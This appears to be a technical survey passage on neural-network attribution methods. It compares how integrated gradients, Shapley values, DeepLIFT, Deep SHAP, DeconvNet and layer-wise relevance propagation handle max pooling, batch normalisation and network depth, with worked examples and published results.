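HiResCAM's guarantee covers only the last convolutional layer of a network that ends in one fully connected layer. VGG-16 has three fully connected layers with ReLUs between them, so its class score is not a fixed weighted sum of the feature maps. HiResCAM still runs on VGG-16, but it is only as accurate as gradient × input on the layers after the feature maps. If one of those layers has saturated, HiResCAM can assign zero to a cell that raised the score.

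The guarantee also covers only the cells of the feature map, not the pixels of the image. Each cell depends on a region of the image, which can be large in a deep network, and enlarging the grid to the size of the image assumes that the evidence lay beneath the cell. Draelos and Carin consider this acceptable because convolutional networks typically preserve spatial relationships. This is reasonable, but their proof does not establish it.

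For sensitive applications, they recommend CAM on a network with global average pooling, or HiResCAM on any convolutional network with a single fully connected layer. This means choosing the architecture to suit the attribution method. They knew of no gradient-based method with a comparable guarantee for every convolutional architecture and layer.

### Dividing credit for a maximum

Average pooling is linear, so its weights determine how much each input contributed, but maximum pooling has no such weights. Suppose a maximum pooling layer receives 3 and 5 and outputs 5, and both inputs are 0 at the baseline. The second input is always the larger on the straight line from (0, 0) to (3, 5), so integrated gradients attributes 0 to the first input and 5 to the second. The Shapley value averages each input's contribution over both orders of restoring the inputs. If the first input is restored first,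 it adds 3 and the second adds 2. If the second is restored first, it adds 5 and the first adds nothing. The Shapley values are therefore 1.5 for the first input and 3.5 for the second.

Both pairs sum to 5, so we can't use completeness to choose between them, and we can't use implementation invariance either. They differ because integrated gradients tracks the value that passed through the layer as the input changed, while the Shapley value also counts what the smaller input would have supplied if the larger one had been missing.

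Integrated gradients and the Shapley value also behave differently near a tie. At (4.99, 5), integrated gradients attributes everything to the second input, and at (5.01, 5) it attributes everything to the first. The Shapley value is close to (2.5, 2.5) in both cases. Neighbouring positions in a feature map often have similar activations, so with integrated gradients, a small change in an image can move the credit at a pooling layer from one position to another.

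### DeepLIFT's multipliers

DeepLIFT multiplies finite-difference ratios backwards through the layers, so it needs an explicit rule for the maximum. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, call these ratios multipliers and require the contributions of the units in every layer to sum to the change in the output. The multiplier of a unit x is its contribution divided by Δx, its own change from the baseline:

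m(x→t) = C(x→t) / Δx

For a layer of units y between x and the output t, multipliers combine as derivatives do:

m(x→t) = Σ_y m(x→y) · m(y→t)

One backward pass can therefore compute all the contributions once each layer has a rule for its multipliers. In a linear layer, the multiplier is the weight. At a nonlinearity with a single input, such as a ReLU, the Rescale rule uses Δy/Δx, the only multiplier that gives the correct total. A maximum has several inputs, so the same total can be divided among them in more than one way.

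In this case, an earlier version of the method, described in *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016), assigns the whole change in the output to the input that is largest in the actual run. With a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (3, 5), the attributions are (0, 5), the same as with integrated gradients. The two methods give different results when a different input is largest at the baseline. With a baseline of (4, 0) and the same input, the maximum rises from 4 to 5, so the attributions should sum to 1.

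| Rule | First input | Second input | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | −2/3 | 5/3 | 1 |
| Shapley value | −1/2 | 3/2 | 1 |
| DeepLIFT, 2016 rule for a maximum | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Derivative at the input × change | 0 | 5 | 5 |

On the line from baseline to input, the first value falls from 4 to 3 and the second rises from 0 to 5. The first is larger for two thirds of the way, so integrated gradients attributes −1 × ⅔ to it and 5 × ⅓ to the second.

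The last row shows the result of using the ordinary derivative at the pooling layer in the backward pass. This is the easiest solution to program, and it fits the reformulation of DeepLIFT by Ancona and colleagues, which handles pooling by giving blocked connections a weight of zero. But the derivative is 1 for the second input, which changed by 5, while the output changed by only 1, so the total attribution is five times too large. The error disappears in a ReLU network with no biases and a baseline of zero, because every hidden activation is zero at the baseline, so a test on a small network of that kind would miss it.

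The 2016 rule avoids this error but can assign a change to the wrong value. If the baseline is (7, 5) and the input is (3, 5), the maximum falls from 7 to 5 because the first value fell. The rule assigns this change to the second value, which is now the largest but has not changed, so its multiplier would be −2 divided by 0, which is undefined.

Shrikumar and colleagues also gave a rule for maxout units, which output the largest of several weighted sums. It splits the line from baseline to input into segments according to which sum is largest, and averages the weights over the segments. A maximum pooling layer is a maxout unit in which each sum contains a single input with weight 1, so both this rule and the paper's rule for a maximum apply to it, but they can assign different contributions. On the example in the table, the maxout rule gives −2/3 and 5/3, while the rule for a maximum gives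 0 and 1.

### Separating positive and negative changes

The 2017 version of DeepLIFT added a rule called RevealCancel, which brings the method closer to the Shapley value. Shrikumar and colleagues illustrate it with a small network that computes the smaller of two numbers. With a baseline of zero, the Rescale rule gives all the credit to the smaller number, although the output depends on both. RevealCancel gives each number half the credit.

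The rule separates the positive and negative changes that reach a nonlinearity. It measures the effect of each with and without the other, and averages the two results. The same calculation works for the maximum of two numbers if a network computes it with a ReLU, as x₁ + ReLU(x₂ − x₁). When x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 5, the ReLU receives +5 from x₂ and −3 from x₁.

- Adding +5 to nothing raises the ReLU's output by 5. Adding it after −3 raises the output from 0 to 2. The average is 3.5.
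- Adding −3 to nothing has no effect. Adding it after +5 lowers the output from 5 to 2. The average is −1.5.

The second input therefore receives 3.5. The first receives 3 − 1.5 = 1.5, where 3 is the amount it supplies directly. These are the Shapley values, whereas the Rescale rule gives (0, 5) on the same network.

An actual max-pooling layer takes the maximum in one operation, so it contains no ReLU to which RevealCancel could apply. Shrikumar and colleagues list how to treat maximum operations, beyond using the gradients, as an open question. Their experiments did not test max pooling, since the network for handwritten digits used convolutions with larger steps instead of pooling, and the network for DNA sequences used global average pooling. RevealCancel did best on the digits, where the task was to erase up to 157 pixels so that the network would classify one digit as another, but this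 result is not evidence about max pooling.

The 2016 version did include networks with maximum pooling. One was a VGG-16 for small photographs, and another classified DNA sequences by whether they contained two particular patterns. On an example sequence, DeepLIFT found both patterns and gradient × input missed one. The evidence is a few such examples, so it shows that the rule can give sensible results but not how often it does.

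### Deep SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took up the open question. Their method, Deep SHAP, keeps DeepLIFT's backward pass but computes the multipliers from Shapley values. For each simple component of the network, such as one pooling operation, it calculates the Shapley value of every input and divides it by that input's difference from its average:

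m(xᵢ→y) = φᵢ / (xᵢ − E[xᵢ])

Lundberg and Lee compute Shapley values for the maximum of M inputs in time proportional to M², instead of the usual exponential time. They sort the inputs and calculate how likely each one is to raise the maximum when the inputs are added in random order. A pooling layer compares only a few values at a time, so this adds little computation.

They compared the result with human judgement. Fifty-two participants read a story about three men who earned money according to the best score any of them achieved. The men answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly and earned $5, which the participants divided among them. The Shapley values are $3, $2 and $0. Either of the first two men could have earned the first $4, so they share it equally, and the first man gets the last dollar because only he could have earned it. A rule that credits only the largest input gives the first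 man all $5. The participants' answers agreed much more closely with the Shapley values than with DeepLIFT.

Lundberg and Lee assume that a good explanation of a model should match one given by a person who understands it. But people who read the story had to divide earnings, which is the problem the Shapley value was designed to solve, so their answers are evidence that people find the Shapley division fair. An engineer who wants to know which position determined a pooled value is asking a different question, and (0, 5) is a good answer to it.

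Attributions for a whole network can be wrong even when those for a single maximum are correct. Lundberg and Lee state that multiplying the results for successive components is an approximation. It also makes the attributions depend on how the network is divided into layers, as they do in DeepLIFT. Suppose a network takes the maximum of four values, (4, 2, 2, 0), with a baseline of zero. It can use one pooling layer, or two layers that take the maximum of each pair and then the maximum of the two results.

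| Pooling | Value 4 | First 2 | Second 2 | Value 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer over all four | 2.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Two layers, in pairs | 2.25 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 |

Both versions compute the same function, and both sets of attributions sum to 4. In the two-layer version, the maximums of the two pairs are 4 and 2, which receive attributions of 3 and 1. The first pair's 3 is then split into 2.25 for the input with the value 4 and 0.75 for the input with the value 2, while the second pair's 1 goes entirely to its only non-zero input, which also has the value 2. The two inputs with the value 2 have the same effect on the function but receive different attributions because of how the layers group them. Deep SHAP is therefore not implementation invariant, although the Shapley value it approximates is.

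Lundberg and Lee also tested the approach on images of handwritten digits, where versions of DeepLIFT closer to the Shapley value did better at turning an 8 into a 3. They used the same trained network as Shrikumar and colleagues, which has no max pooling, so the story about the three men is their only direct test of a maximum. That test involves no trained network.

### Pooling in attribution software

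Most people use these methods through software libraries, which need separate code for each type of layer. According to the SHAP library's documentation, the attributions from its version of Deep SHAP sum to the difference between the current output and the average output on a set of background examples. The *attribution algorithms* page for Captum, a widely used PyTorch library, states that its version of DeepLIFT supports only the Rescale rule, so RevealCancel is not available there.

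Maximum pooling has caused bugs in Captum. A 2020 user report on Lightrun's page *pytorch captum layerdeeplift fails when used on a maxpooling layer* describes a crash when computing DeepLIFT attributions at the maximum pooling layers of VGG-16, although average pooling worked. The error message contains mismatched grid sizes of 28 and 14, the sizes before and after a pooling layer that halves the grid. The user could not tell whether this was a limitation of DeepLIFT or a mistake in the code.

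A later bug report on GitHub describes an error that could give wrong numbers without a crash to alert the user. Between versions 0.5.0 and 0.6.0, Captum changed how it formats the gradients it passes to its DeepLIFT rules. Its developers updated some of the rules but apparently not the one for maximum pooling, which then read only the first entry of the gradient.

A completeness check might not expose this error. In the code quoted in the 2020 report, the pooling rule uses that gradient only where an activation barely differs from its baseline value. If the later version did the same, a wrong multiplier at such a position would multiply a change of almost zero, so the total would stay nearly correct. The inputs that feed into that position could still receive wrong attributions, because their individual changes may be large but cancel out. The bug reports show how the code failed, but not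 how far off the attributions were on real networks.

The way a programmer writes a layer can also affect the attributions. Libraries often attach their rules to layer objects, and according to a comment in Captum's current source code, this mechanism misses operations written as direct function calls. Any operation the library misses gets the ordinary derivative instead of DeepLIFT's ratio. Captum's current code has additional functions to catch these calls, including calls to maximum pooling.

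Some libraries check the total automatically. In tangermeme, a library for models of DNA sequences, the *deep lift shap* function warns by default when the completeness error exceeds 0.001. This check would detect the fivefold error from using the plain derivative at a maximum, but not a correct total that is divided wrongly. The function also lets users supply rules for additional nonlinear operations.

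### How maximum pooling changes DeconvNet maps

In the cases so far, pooling changed how a method divided up the score. With DeconvNet, one of the earliest visualisation methods for convolutional networks, pooling determines whether the result is noise or a recognisable picture.

*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) introduced DeconvNet as a way to run a network backwards from an activation to the pixels. Maximum pooling discards the positions of its inputs, so the method records where each maximum was, in variables called switches, and sends the backward signal to those positions. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) shows that these steps match the calculation of the gradient everywhere except at the ReLUs. If z is the input to a ReLU and R is the signal coming back to it, the methods differ as follows:

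- The gradient passes R on if z is positive.
- DeconvNet passes R on if R is positive.
- Guided backpropagation passes R on if both are positive.

*Striving for Simplicity* (2014) reported that DeconvNet did not always work well on networks without max pooling, and proposed guided backpropagation as an alternative. This method produced sharp images without switches, so it seemed to solve the architecture problem.

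*A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) explained both observations using an untrained network with one convolutional layer of random filters, followed by ReLUs and a random linear layer. At each image patch y, the backward pass adds up the filters w, each multiplied by a weight from the linear layer.

A filter w activates its ReLU on an image patch y only if w·y is positive. When random filters that meet this condition are added together, their components at right angles to y cancel, but their components along y are all positive, so the sum is roughly proportional to the patch. Guided backpropagation sums these active filters with positive weights only, so it reproduces the image, whatever class it is meant to explain. The gradient uses the active filters with both positive and negative weights, which cancel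 and leave noise. DeconvNet uses positive weights but includes the inactive filters, and the average of all random filters is zero, so it also gives noise.

Adding maximum pooling after the ReLUs makes DeconvNet reproduce the image too. The switches send the signal only to the largest value in each pooling window, and since a ReLU never outputs less than zero, that value most likely comes from an active filter. DeconvNet therefore adds up mostly active filters with positive weights, as guided backpropagation does. The match is imperfect because some active filters don't have the largest value in their window and some windows contain no active filter. Nie and colleagues suggest that this explains the texture-like patterns in DeconvNet pictures.

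Their experiment agreed with the analysis. In a network with 256 random filters, the DeconvNet map for a photograph of a tabby cat was noise until a max-pooling layer was added, after which it showed the cat. The added layer did not noticeably affect the other two methods. It also matters that convolutional filters are small, because fewer random filters are enough to reproduce a small patch. Guided backpropagation gave a worse picture in a fully connected network with 70,000 hidden units than in a convolutional network with 64 filters, even though the fully connected network was given a smaller image.

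The exact argument no longer applies to a trained network, because its filters are not random. Nie and colleagues argue that the trained filters remove some patches, such as those without edges, and that both methods reproduce the rest. This would explain why the maps look like a cleaned-up drawing of the object. The argument uses an approximation based on the similar distributions of weights in one layer of VGG-16, but the experiments support it. On 10,000 images, switching the class being explained changed the gradient map far more than the DeconvNet or guided backpropagation map. When a tiny change to a photograph of a panda made VGG-16 classify it as a busby, a tall fur hat, the gradient map changed considerably and the other two stayed almost the same.

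These tests are evidence against DeconvNet and guided backpropagation, since an explanation of "panda" should differ from an explanation of "busby". They don't show that the gradient map is accurate, because it also changed with the class in the random network, where it was noise.

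## Batch normalisation and layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) needs a rule for every type of layer. Batch normalisation only scales and shifts its input after training, but it still causes difficulties for LRP. An engineer can pass relevance through the layer unchanged, give the layer its own rule or merge it into a neighbouring layer. The network computes the same function in each case, but LRP can assign different relevance to the inputs.

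### The ε, γ and z+ rules

The common variants of the basic LRP rule differ mainly in how they treat negative contributions. Let zᵢₖ = aᵢwᵢₖ be the contribution of unit i to unit k.

The **ε rule** is the basic rule with a small stabilising term in the denominator:

Rᵢ = Σₖ [ zᵢₖ / (Σₕ zₕₖ + ε·sign(Σₕ zₕₖ)) ] · Rₖ

The **γ rule** gives extra weight to positive contributions. Here w⁺ equals w if w is positive and zero otherwise:

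Rᵢ = Σₖ [ aᵢ(wᵢₖ + γwᵢₖ⁺) / Σₕ aₕ(wₕₖ + γwₕₖ⁺) ] · Rₖ

With γ = 0 this is the ε rule without its stabiliser. As γ grows towards infinity, it becomes the **z+ rule**, which ignores negative contributions altogether:

Rᵢ = Σₖ [ zᵢₖ⁺ / Σₕ zₕₖ⁺ ] · Rₖ

The z+ rule, also known as α1β0, belongs to a family of rules that divide α times a unit's relevance among the positive contributions and subtract β times the relevance from the negative ones, with α − β = 1. If a unit with relevance 10 receives 3 from one input and −1 from another, the rules give the following results.

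| Rule | Input that supplied 3 | Input that supplied −1 |
|---|---|---|
| ε | 15 | −5 |
| γ, with γ = 1 | 12 | −2 |
| z+ (α1β0) | 10 | 0 |
| α2β1 | 20 | −10 |

The z+ rule avoids the very large positive and negative relevance scores that the ε rule produces when contributions nearly cancel, but it discards all negative contributions to the output. The γ rule is a compromise between the two, but it requires the user to choose a value for γ.

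A value of γ that works well for one architecture can work badly for another. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, arranged four photographs in a grid and measured how much of the positive relevance fell on the photograph of the class being explained. On the convolutional networks VGG19 and ResNet-152, values of γ up to 0.01 did poorly and values from 0.1 upwards did well. For the image transformer SwinV2-Tiny, Binder (2026) describes γ = 10 as too low and γ = 1,000 as appropriate.

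### One function, different attributions

After training, batch normalisation uses a stored mean m and variance v, a learned scale g and shift h, and a small constant c that prevents division by zero:

BN(x) = g·(x − m)/√(v + c) + h = s·x + t

where s = g/√(v + c) and t = h − s·m. Both s and t are fixed numbers for each channel, unlike in layer normalisation. The scale s can be negative, because training can make g negative.

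Suppose a linear layer with weights (3, −1) and no bias receives the inputs (1, 1), and the normalisation after it multiplies by s = −1 and adds t = 3. The linear layer outputs 3 − 1 = 2, and the normalisation turns this into −2 + 3 = 1. LRP therefore divides a relevance of 1 between the two inputs.

If the normalisation passes its relevance back unchanged, the z+ rule at the linear layer operates on contributions of 3 and −1. It assigns the full relevance of 1 to the first input.

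The two layers are equivalent to one linear layer with weights (−3, 1) and a bias of 3. In this form the inputs contribute −3 and 1, so the z+ rule assigns all the relevance, 1, to the second input.

This assumes that the bias receives no relevance. Some versions of LRP treat the bias as an extra input, which makes the positive contributions 1 from the second input and 3 from the bias. Samek, Arras and colleagues note in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks* that the inputs may not explain the part of the output that comes from biases, so conservation holds only approximately.

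A third option is to keep the normalisation as a separate linear layer and apply the z+ rule to it. The layer below contributes −2 and the constant contributes 3, so the constant receives all the relevance. If the rule excludes the constant, no positive contribution remains and the rule divides zero by zero.

| How LRP treats the normalisation | First input | Second input | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
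| Passed through unchanged | 1 | 0 | none |
| Merged, bias takes no share | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Merged, bias takes a share | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Separate layer, bias takes a share | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The function in this small example is −3x₁ + x₂ + 3, and the first input lowered the output by 3 while the second raised it by 1. Passing relevance through unchanged therefore credits the first input, even though it lowered the output. Merging correctly credits the second input but doesn't show the larger, negative effect of the first. The ε rule gives (−3, 1) for both the merged and the separate form if biases keep their share, so those two forms disagree under the z+ rule because it treats positive and negative contributions separately.

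### Merging the layers

Normalisation was a problem for LRP before batch normalisation became standard. Older convolutional networks used local renormalisation, which divides each activation by a quantity that grows with the activations around it. That divisor depends on the input, so the layer cannot be merged into an adjacent linear layer. *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers* (Binder, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) instead uses a first-order approximation that can give negative relevance to the neighbours that suppressed a unit. In a pixel-flipping test on small photographs with the ε rule, the area under the falling score (lower is better) was 37.10 when the layer was ignored and 35.47 with the approximation. On the larger ImageNet photographs, the approximation made the z+ heatmaps slightly worse, by 1.98.

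Batch normalisation is usually handled by canonization, which rewrites the network without changing its function so that the established rules apply. The steps depend on the order of the layers. Guillemot, Heusele and colleagues (2020), in *Breaking Batch Normalization for better explainability of Deep Neural Networks*, showed how to merge the normalisation with a linear layer before or after it. Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*, extended the procedure to more complicated architectures.

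**Linear layer, then normalisation.** VGG networks with batch normalisation, ResNets and EfficientNets use this order. Substituting one formula into the other gives

s(Wx + b) + t = (sW)x + (sb + t)

The merged layer multiplies all the weights leading to an output channel by that channel's s. If s is positive, every contribution to the channel is scaled by the same factor, so each input's share under the z+ rule stays the same unless the bias is included. Merging then gives nearly the same result as passing relevance through the batch normalisation layer unchanged. The contributions change sign, and different inputs receive relevance, as in the example, only if s is negative.

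**Normalisation, then linear layer.** Here the scaling applies to the inputs of the linear layer:

W(s·x + t) + b = (Ws)x + (Wt + b)

Each input channel has its own s and t, so merging can change the shares even if every scale is positive.

Padding complicates this case. Many convolutions surround their input with zeros so that the filter can reach the edges. The network adds these zeros after the normalisation, so they don't receive the shift t. In an example from Pahde and colleagues with a shift of 1 and a 2 × 2 filter of ones, the shift adds 4 to the output where the filter lies fully inside the image, 2 along the edges and 1 at the corners. The merged layer therefore needs a bias that varies with position, while a standard convolution stores one bias per output channel. Pahde and colleagues calculate these biases by passing a constant image with the value t through the original convolution.

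**Normalisation, ReLU, then linear layer.** This is the order in DenseNets, where each block receives the outputs of many earlier blocks. The normalisation can't merge backwards, because the earlier layers also feed other blocks, and the ReLU separates it from the next convolution. Pahde and colleagues solve this by swapping the normalisation and the ReLU, which requires a ReLU with a different threshold:

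ReLU(BN(x)) = BN(ReLU_thresh(x))

The threshold is z = −t/s, the input at which the normalisation outputs zero. If s is positive, the new function returns the larger of x and z. If s is negative, it returns the smaller. (The paper's formula has −z instead of z when s is negative, which is a misprint.) The normalisation now comes directly before the convolution, so the two can merge.

With s = −1 and t = 3, the threshold is 3. An input of 2 passes unchanged, and the normalisation turns it into 1, as before. An input of 5 becomes 3, which the normalisation turns into 0, the same value the original ReLU would have output.

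However, after the swap, a channel that the original ReLU had switched off sends the value z into the merged convolution, where the new bias cancels its effect. If z is 3 and the next weight was −1, the merged weight is 1, so the channel contributes 3 and the bias contributes −3. The z+ rule can then assign relevance to a channel that had no activation in the original network.

In Relation Networks, which answer questions about images, the last normalisation in the image-processing part feeds a layer with 180 inputs: 24 features for each of two image positions, two coordinates for each position and 128 numbers that represent the question. Only the 48 image features have passed through the normalisation, so merging it into this layer rescales only their weights.

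Users rarely merge the layers by hand. Zennit, an LRP library that Anders, Neumann and colleagues (2021) describe in *Software for Dataset-wide XAI*, merges them temporarily while it computes attributions.

### Whether canonization improves the attributions

Guillemot and colleagues judged their heatmaps by eye, expecting a good one to mark the pixels a person would choose. Such a match is weak evidence about what the network used. In convolutional networks for handwritten digits and small photographs, merging the normalisation gave better heatmaps than skipping it. In fully connected networks with batch normalisation, the heatmaps highlighted the whole centre of the image with either method. *Measurably Stronger Explanation Reliability via Model Canonization* (2022) later measured improvements on VGG-16 and ResNet-18.

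The most extensive comparison is by Pahde and colleagues, who tested pretrained networks on photographs from 50 randomly chosen ImageNet classes. They used three sets of rules. The first, Excitation Backprop, is equivalent to using the z+ rule throughout the network. The other two use the ε rule in fully connected layers, but one uses the z+ rule in convolutional layers and the other uses the α2β1 rule.

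To measure faithfulness, they blurred regions in order of relevance and averaged the fall in the class score. They also measured the share of relevance inside a box around the object. Higher values are better on both measures. Each cell below shows the values before and after canonization.

| Network and measure | Excitation Backprop | z+ and ε | α2β1 and ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, faithfulness | 0.35 → 0.36 | 0.36 → 0.39 | 0.38 → 0.39 |
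| VGG-16, share in box | 0.68 → 0.70 | 0.64 → 0.71 | 0.65 → 0.77 |
| ResNet-18, faithfulness | 0.29 → 0.29 | 0.30 → 0.30 | 0.32 → 0.32 |
| ResNet-18, share in box | 0.66 → 0.67 | 0.65 → 0.69 | 0.69 → 0.75 |
| EfficientNet-B0, faithfulness | 0.24 → 0.27 | 0.28 → 0.30 | 0.29 → 0.20 |
| EfficientNet-B0, share in box | 0.79 → 0.72 | 0.69 → 0.79 | 0.79 → 0.73 |
| DenseNet-121, faithfulness | 0.15 → 0.31 | 0.26 → 0.33 | 0.25 → 0.33 |
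| DenseNet-121, share in box | 0.53 → 0.73 | 0.71 → 0.77 | 0.68 → 0.81 |

DenseNet gained the most from canonization. With the z+ and ε rules, the average sensitivity of its heatmaps to small changes in the input also fell from 0.63 to 0.19. Before canonization, many of its heatmaps had concentrated on small groups of pixels that mattered little to the score. On a second set of photographs, Pascal VOC, canonization raised the faithfulness of Excitation Backprop on the larger DenseNet-161 from 0.05 to 0.23.

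Faithfulness rose only slightly on VGG-16 and stayed the same on ResNet-18. This is consistent with the algebra: merging a normalisation layer into the layer before it often leaves the relevance shares unchanged, whereas DenseNet's layer order changes the quantities that LRP divides by. The comparison doesn't prove this explanation. Pahde and colleagues list rules only for convolutional and fully connected layers, so it is unclear how relevance passed through the normalisation layers in the original networks. ResNets, EfficientNets and DenseNets also needed a separate rewrite for their skip connections.

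Canonization lowered the faithfulness of the α2β1 rules on EfficientNet-B0 from 0.29 to 0.20, and on Pascal VOC from 0.18 to 0.11. Pahde and colleagues conclude that α2β1 is a poor choice for EfficientNets. On the larger EfficientNet-B4, canonization lowered the faithfulness of these rules on ImageNet from 0.15 to 0.13 but improved localisation, raising the share in the box from 0.53 to 0.67.

Pahde and colleagues also measured how much a heatmap depends on the class it explains. Excitation Backprop's heatmaps hardly depended on the class on VGG-16, ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0, scoring between 0.97 and 1.00 with or without canonization. On DenseNet-121, the score rose from 0.75 to 0.89 with canonization, so the large gain in faithfulness came with less dependence on the class. Pahde and colleagues attribute such increases to heatmaps that focus more on the object and therefore look similar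 whichever class they explain.

The Relation Network experiments used computer-generated scenes with masks showing the objects needed to answer each question. With a rule set designed for this network, canonization raised the share of relevance inside the mask from 0.75 to 0.83 on simple questions and from 0.79 to 0.86 on complex ones. With Excitation Backprop, which differs from that rule set only in the first convolution, canonization lowered the share from 0.76 to 0.70 and from 0.82 to 0.77. Faithfulness changed by at most 0.01 in all four cases.

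The best propagation rules can also depend on whether the network has been canonized. Pahde and colleagues divided a VGG-13 into four groups of layers and tried every combination of six γ values across the groups, with and without canonization, making 2,592 settings. Canonization strongly affected which γ in the early layers gave the most faithful heatmaps. An engineer who merges batch normalisation layers into their neighbours may therefore have to tune γ again.

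### Why merge, if the forms are equivalent?

Critics can object that the merged network is only one of many that compute the same function, and that the function gives no reason to prefer it. Rao and colleagues show that the choice among such networks can greatly change the attributions. They built a version of VGG19 in which only one of four images in a grid could affect the score. They then added a layer with two units that summed the activations from the other three images, one with a positive sign and one with a negative sign. The two sums cancelled, so the output stayed the same. But the z+ rule ignores the negative sum, so it sent nearly all the relevance to images that could not have affected the score.

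Merging adjacent linear layers would undo this construction, because the two opposite weights would add to zero. But the layers could not be merged if both units computed the same positive sum and passed it through a ReLU before feeding it onwards with weights of 1 and −1, and the z+ rule would again ignore the negative contribution. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such exact cancellation, but the example shows that canonization does not make LRP implementation invariant. It removes only the differences that come from splitting up a chain of linear operations.

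The merged form can also be the less natural one. Suppose a normalisation receives activations of 10 and 1, subtracts stored means of 9 and 0, and passes 1 and 1 to a linear layer with weights (1, 1). The output is 2. If relevance passes through the normalisation unchanged, each channel receives 1. After merging, the contributions are 10 and 1 with a bias of −9, so if the bias takes no share, the z+ rule gives the channels 1.82 and 0.18. The first division uses each channel's stored mean as the baseline and the second uses zero, and the function alone does not determine which baseline is right.

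Merging makes results comparable, because two engineers whose code arranges the same linear operations differently will get the same heatmap if both merge. In the table's twelve ImageNet comparisons, merging also raised faithfulness in eight, left it unchanged in three and lowered it in one. Merging is therefore a sensible default, though the case for it is strong on DenseNets and much weaker on ResNet-18. It is not a reason to trust the z+ rule's results, since the merged form in the first example still hid the input with the larger effect.

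Canonization also can't change what a network learned while training with batch normalisation. Rao and colleagues found that blurring gradient × input heatmaps made them localise much better on VGG19, but not on the version with batch normalisation. They suggest that the normalisation centres activations around zero, which makes the sign of each contribution close to random and leaves the evidence for or against a class in the biases. Canonization would not help, because gradient × input gives the same attributions before and after it.

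## Many convolutional layers: how attribution changes with depth

Merging or skipping a batch normalisation layer changes how LRP divides relevance at one point in the network. In a deep convolutional network, LRP makes dozens of these divisions in a row, and a rule that is reasonable for one layer can fail over many. The z+ rule is the best-studied example. In a single layer, it passes a unit's relevance to the inputs that raised the unit's activation and keeps the total unchanged. After many layers, the map hardly depends on the class being explained.

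### Why the z+ rule loses the class

For a given image, the z+ rule propagates relevance back through a layer by multiplying the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries. Each column shows how one unit's relevance is divided among its inputs. The full backward pass multiplies the starting relevance by a product of such matrices, one for each layer.

Suppose every layer has two units and uses the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). (Dividing by 3 would make each column sum to one, as conservation requires, without changing the proportions.) Relevance that starts on the first unit reaches the layer below in the ratio 2 to 1, and relevance from the second in the ratio 1 to 2. The fourth power of this matrix has rows (41, 40) and (40, 41), so after four layers the two inputs receive 50.6% and 49.4% of the relevance if it started on the first unit, and the reverse if it started on the second.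 After 16 layers, the shares differ by one part in 43 million, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds away.

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, proved a general version for layers with different matrices. Their theorem concerns an infinite sequence of non-negative matrices of limited size that approaches a limit. If the limit has no column of zeros and no two columns at right angles, the product converges to a matrix of rank one, whose columns all point in the same direction. Such a matrix has the form C = c·γᵀ, so for any relevance v that arrives from the later layers,

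C·v = c · (γᵀv)

The result is always the map c multiplied by a single number. The later layers and the choice of class affect only that number, and rescaling the map for display removes the effect of the number's size.

Geometrically, the proof starts from the cone spanned by the columns of a non-negative matrix. Multiplying by another non-negative matrix mixes these columns with non-negative weights, so the new columns lie inside the old cone and span one that can be narrower but never wider. A matrix with negative entries can widen the cone again. Multiplying the example matrix by one with rows (2, −1) and (−1, 2) gives rows (3, 0) and (0, 3), which separate the two units completely.

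The problem is easy to miss because c still depends on the image and the early layers, so the map can outline an object neatly. The z+ rule also conserves the total at every layer, so a completeness check doesn't reveal the problem.

Unlike fully connected layers, convolutions only partly meet the theorem's conditions. A 1 × 1 convolution doesn't mix positions, so the columns for different positions are orthogonal. Relevance then converges separately at each position, and later layers can still affect how much each position receives. Larger filters overlap, so the convergence spreads across the image, but more slowly than in fully connected layers.

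The theorem doesn't establish how close a network with a finite number of layers comes to the limit, so Sixt and colleagues simulated chains of random matrices with the dimensions of VGG-16's layers. The non-negative chains converged exponentially and reached a single direction, up to rounding error, after seven multiplications.

### Which methods converge in trained networks

Sixt and colleagues then tested VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a six-layer network for small photographs, using 200 images and three tests:

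- They explained a random class instead of the correct one and compared the two maps.
- They replaced the network's weights with random values, starting from the last layer, and checked whether the map changed.
- They started the backward pass from two random relevance vectors and measured the cosine similarity of the results, where 1 means the same direction.

For DeepLIFT and gradient × input, the maps for the correct and the random class had a structural similarity (where 1 means identical) of between 0.4 and 0.8. For the z+ rule and most other methods with modified backward rules, it was very close to 1. On VGG-16, the z+ rule's maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" in the same photograph were almost indistinguishable. This agrees with the class scores near 1 that Pahde and colleagues measured for Excitation Backprop.

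In the third test, every method reached a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 except DeepLIFT, gradient × input and LRP α5β4, a variant of LRP with unusually strong negative relevance. LRP α5β4 converged less on VGG-16 but gave noisier maps. With the z+ rule, the median similarity exceeded 0.999999 even on the six-layer network, so convergence doesn't require great depth.

The theorem explains only some of these failures. The α2β1 rule converged even though it has negative entries. Guided backpropagation and DeconvNet apply a ReLU to the backward signal, so their backward pass isn't a product of fixed matrices. The analysis by Nie and colleagues fits these two methods better.

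DeepLIFT tracks positive and negative contributions separately, but a negative weight turns one into the other, and this exchange prevents convergence. Sixt and colleagues confirmed this explanation by removing the exchange, which left two separate chains of matrices, and the modified method converged. The experiment is good evidence because it changes only one part of the method.

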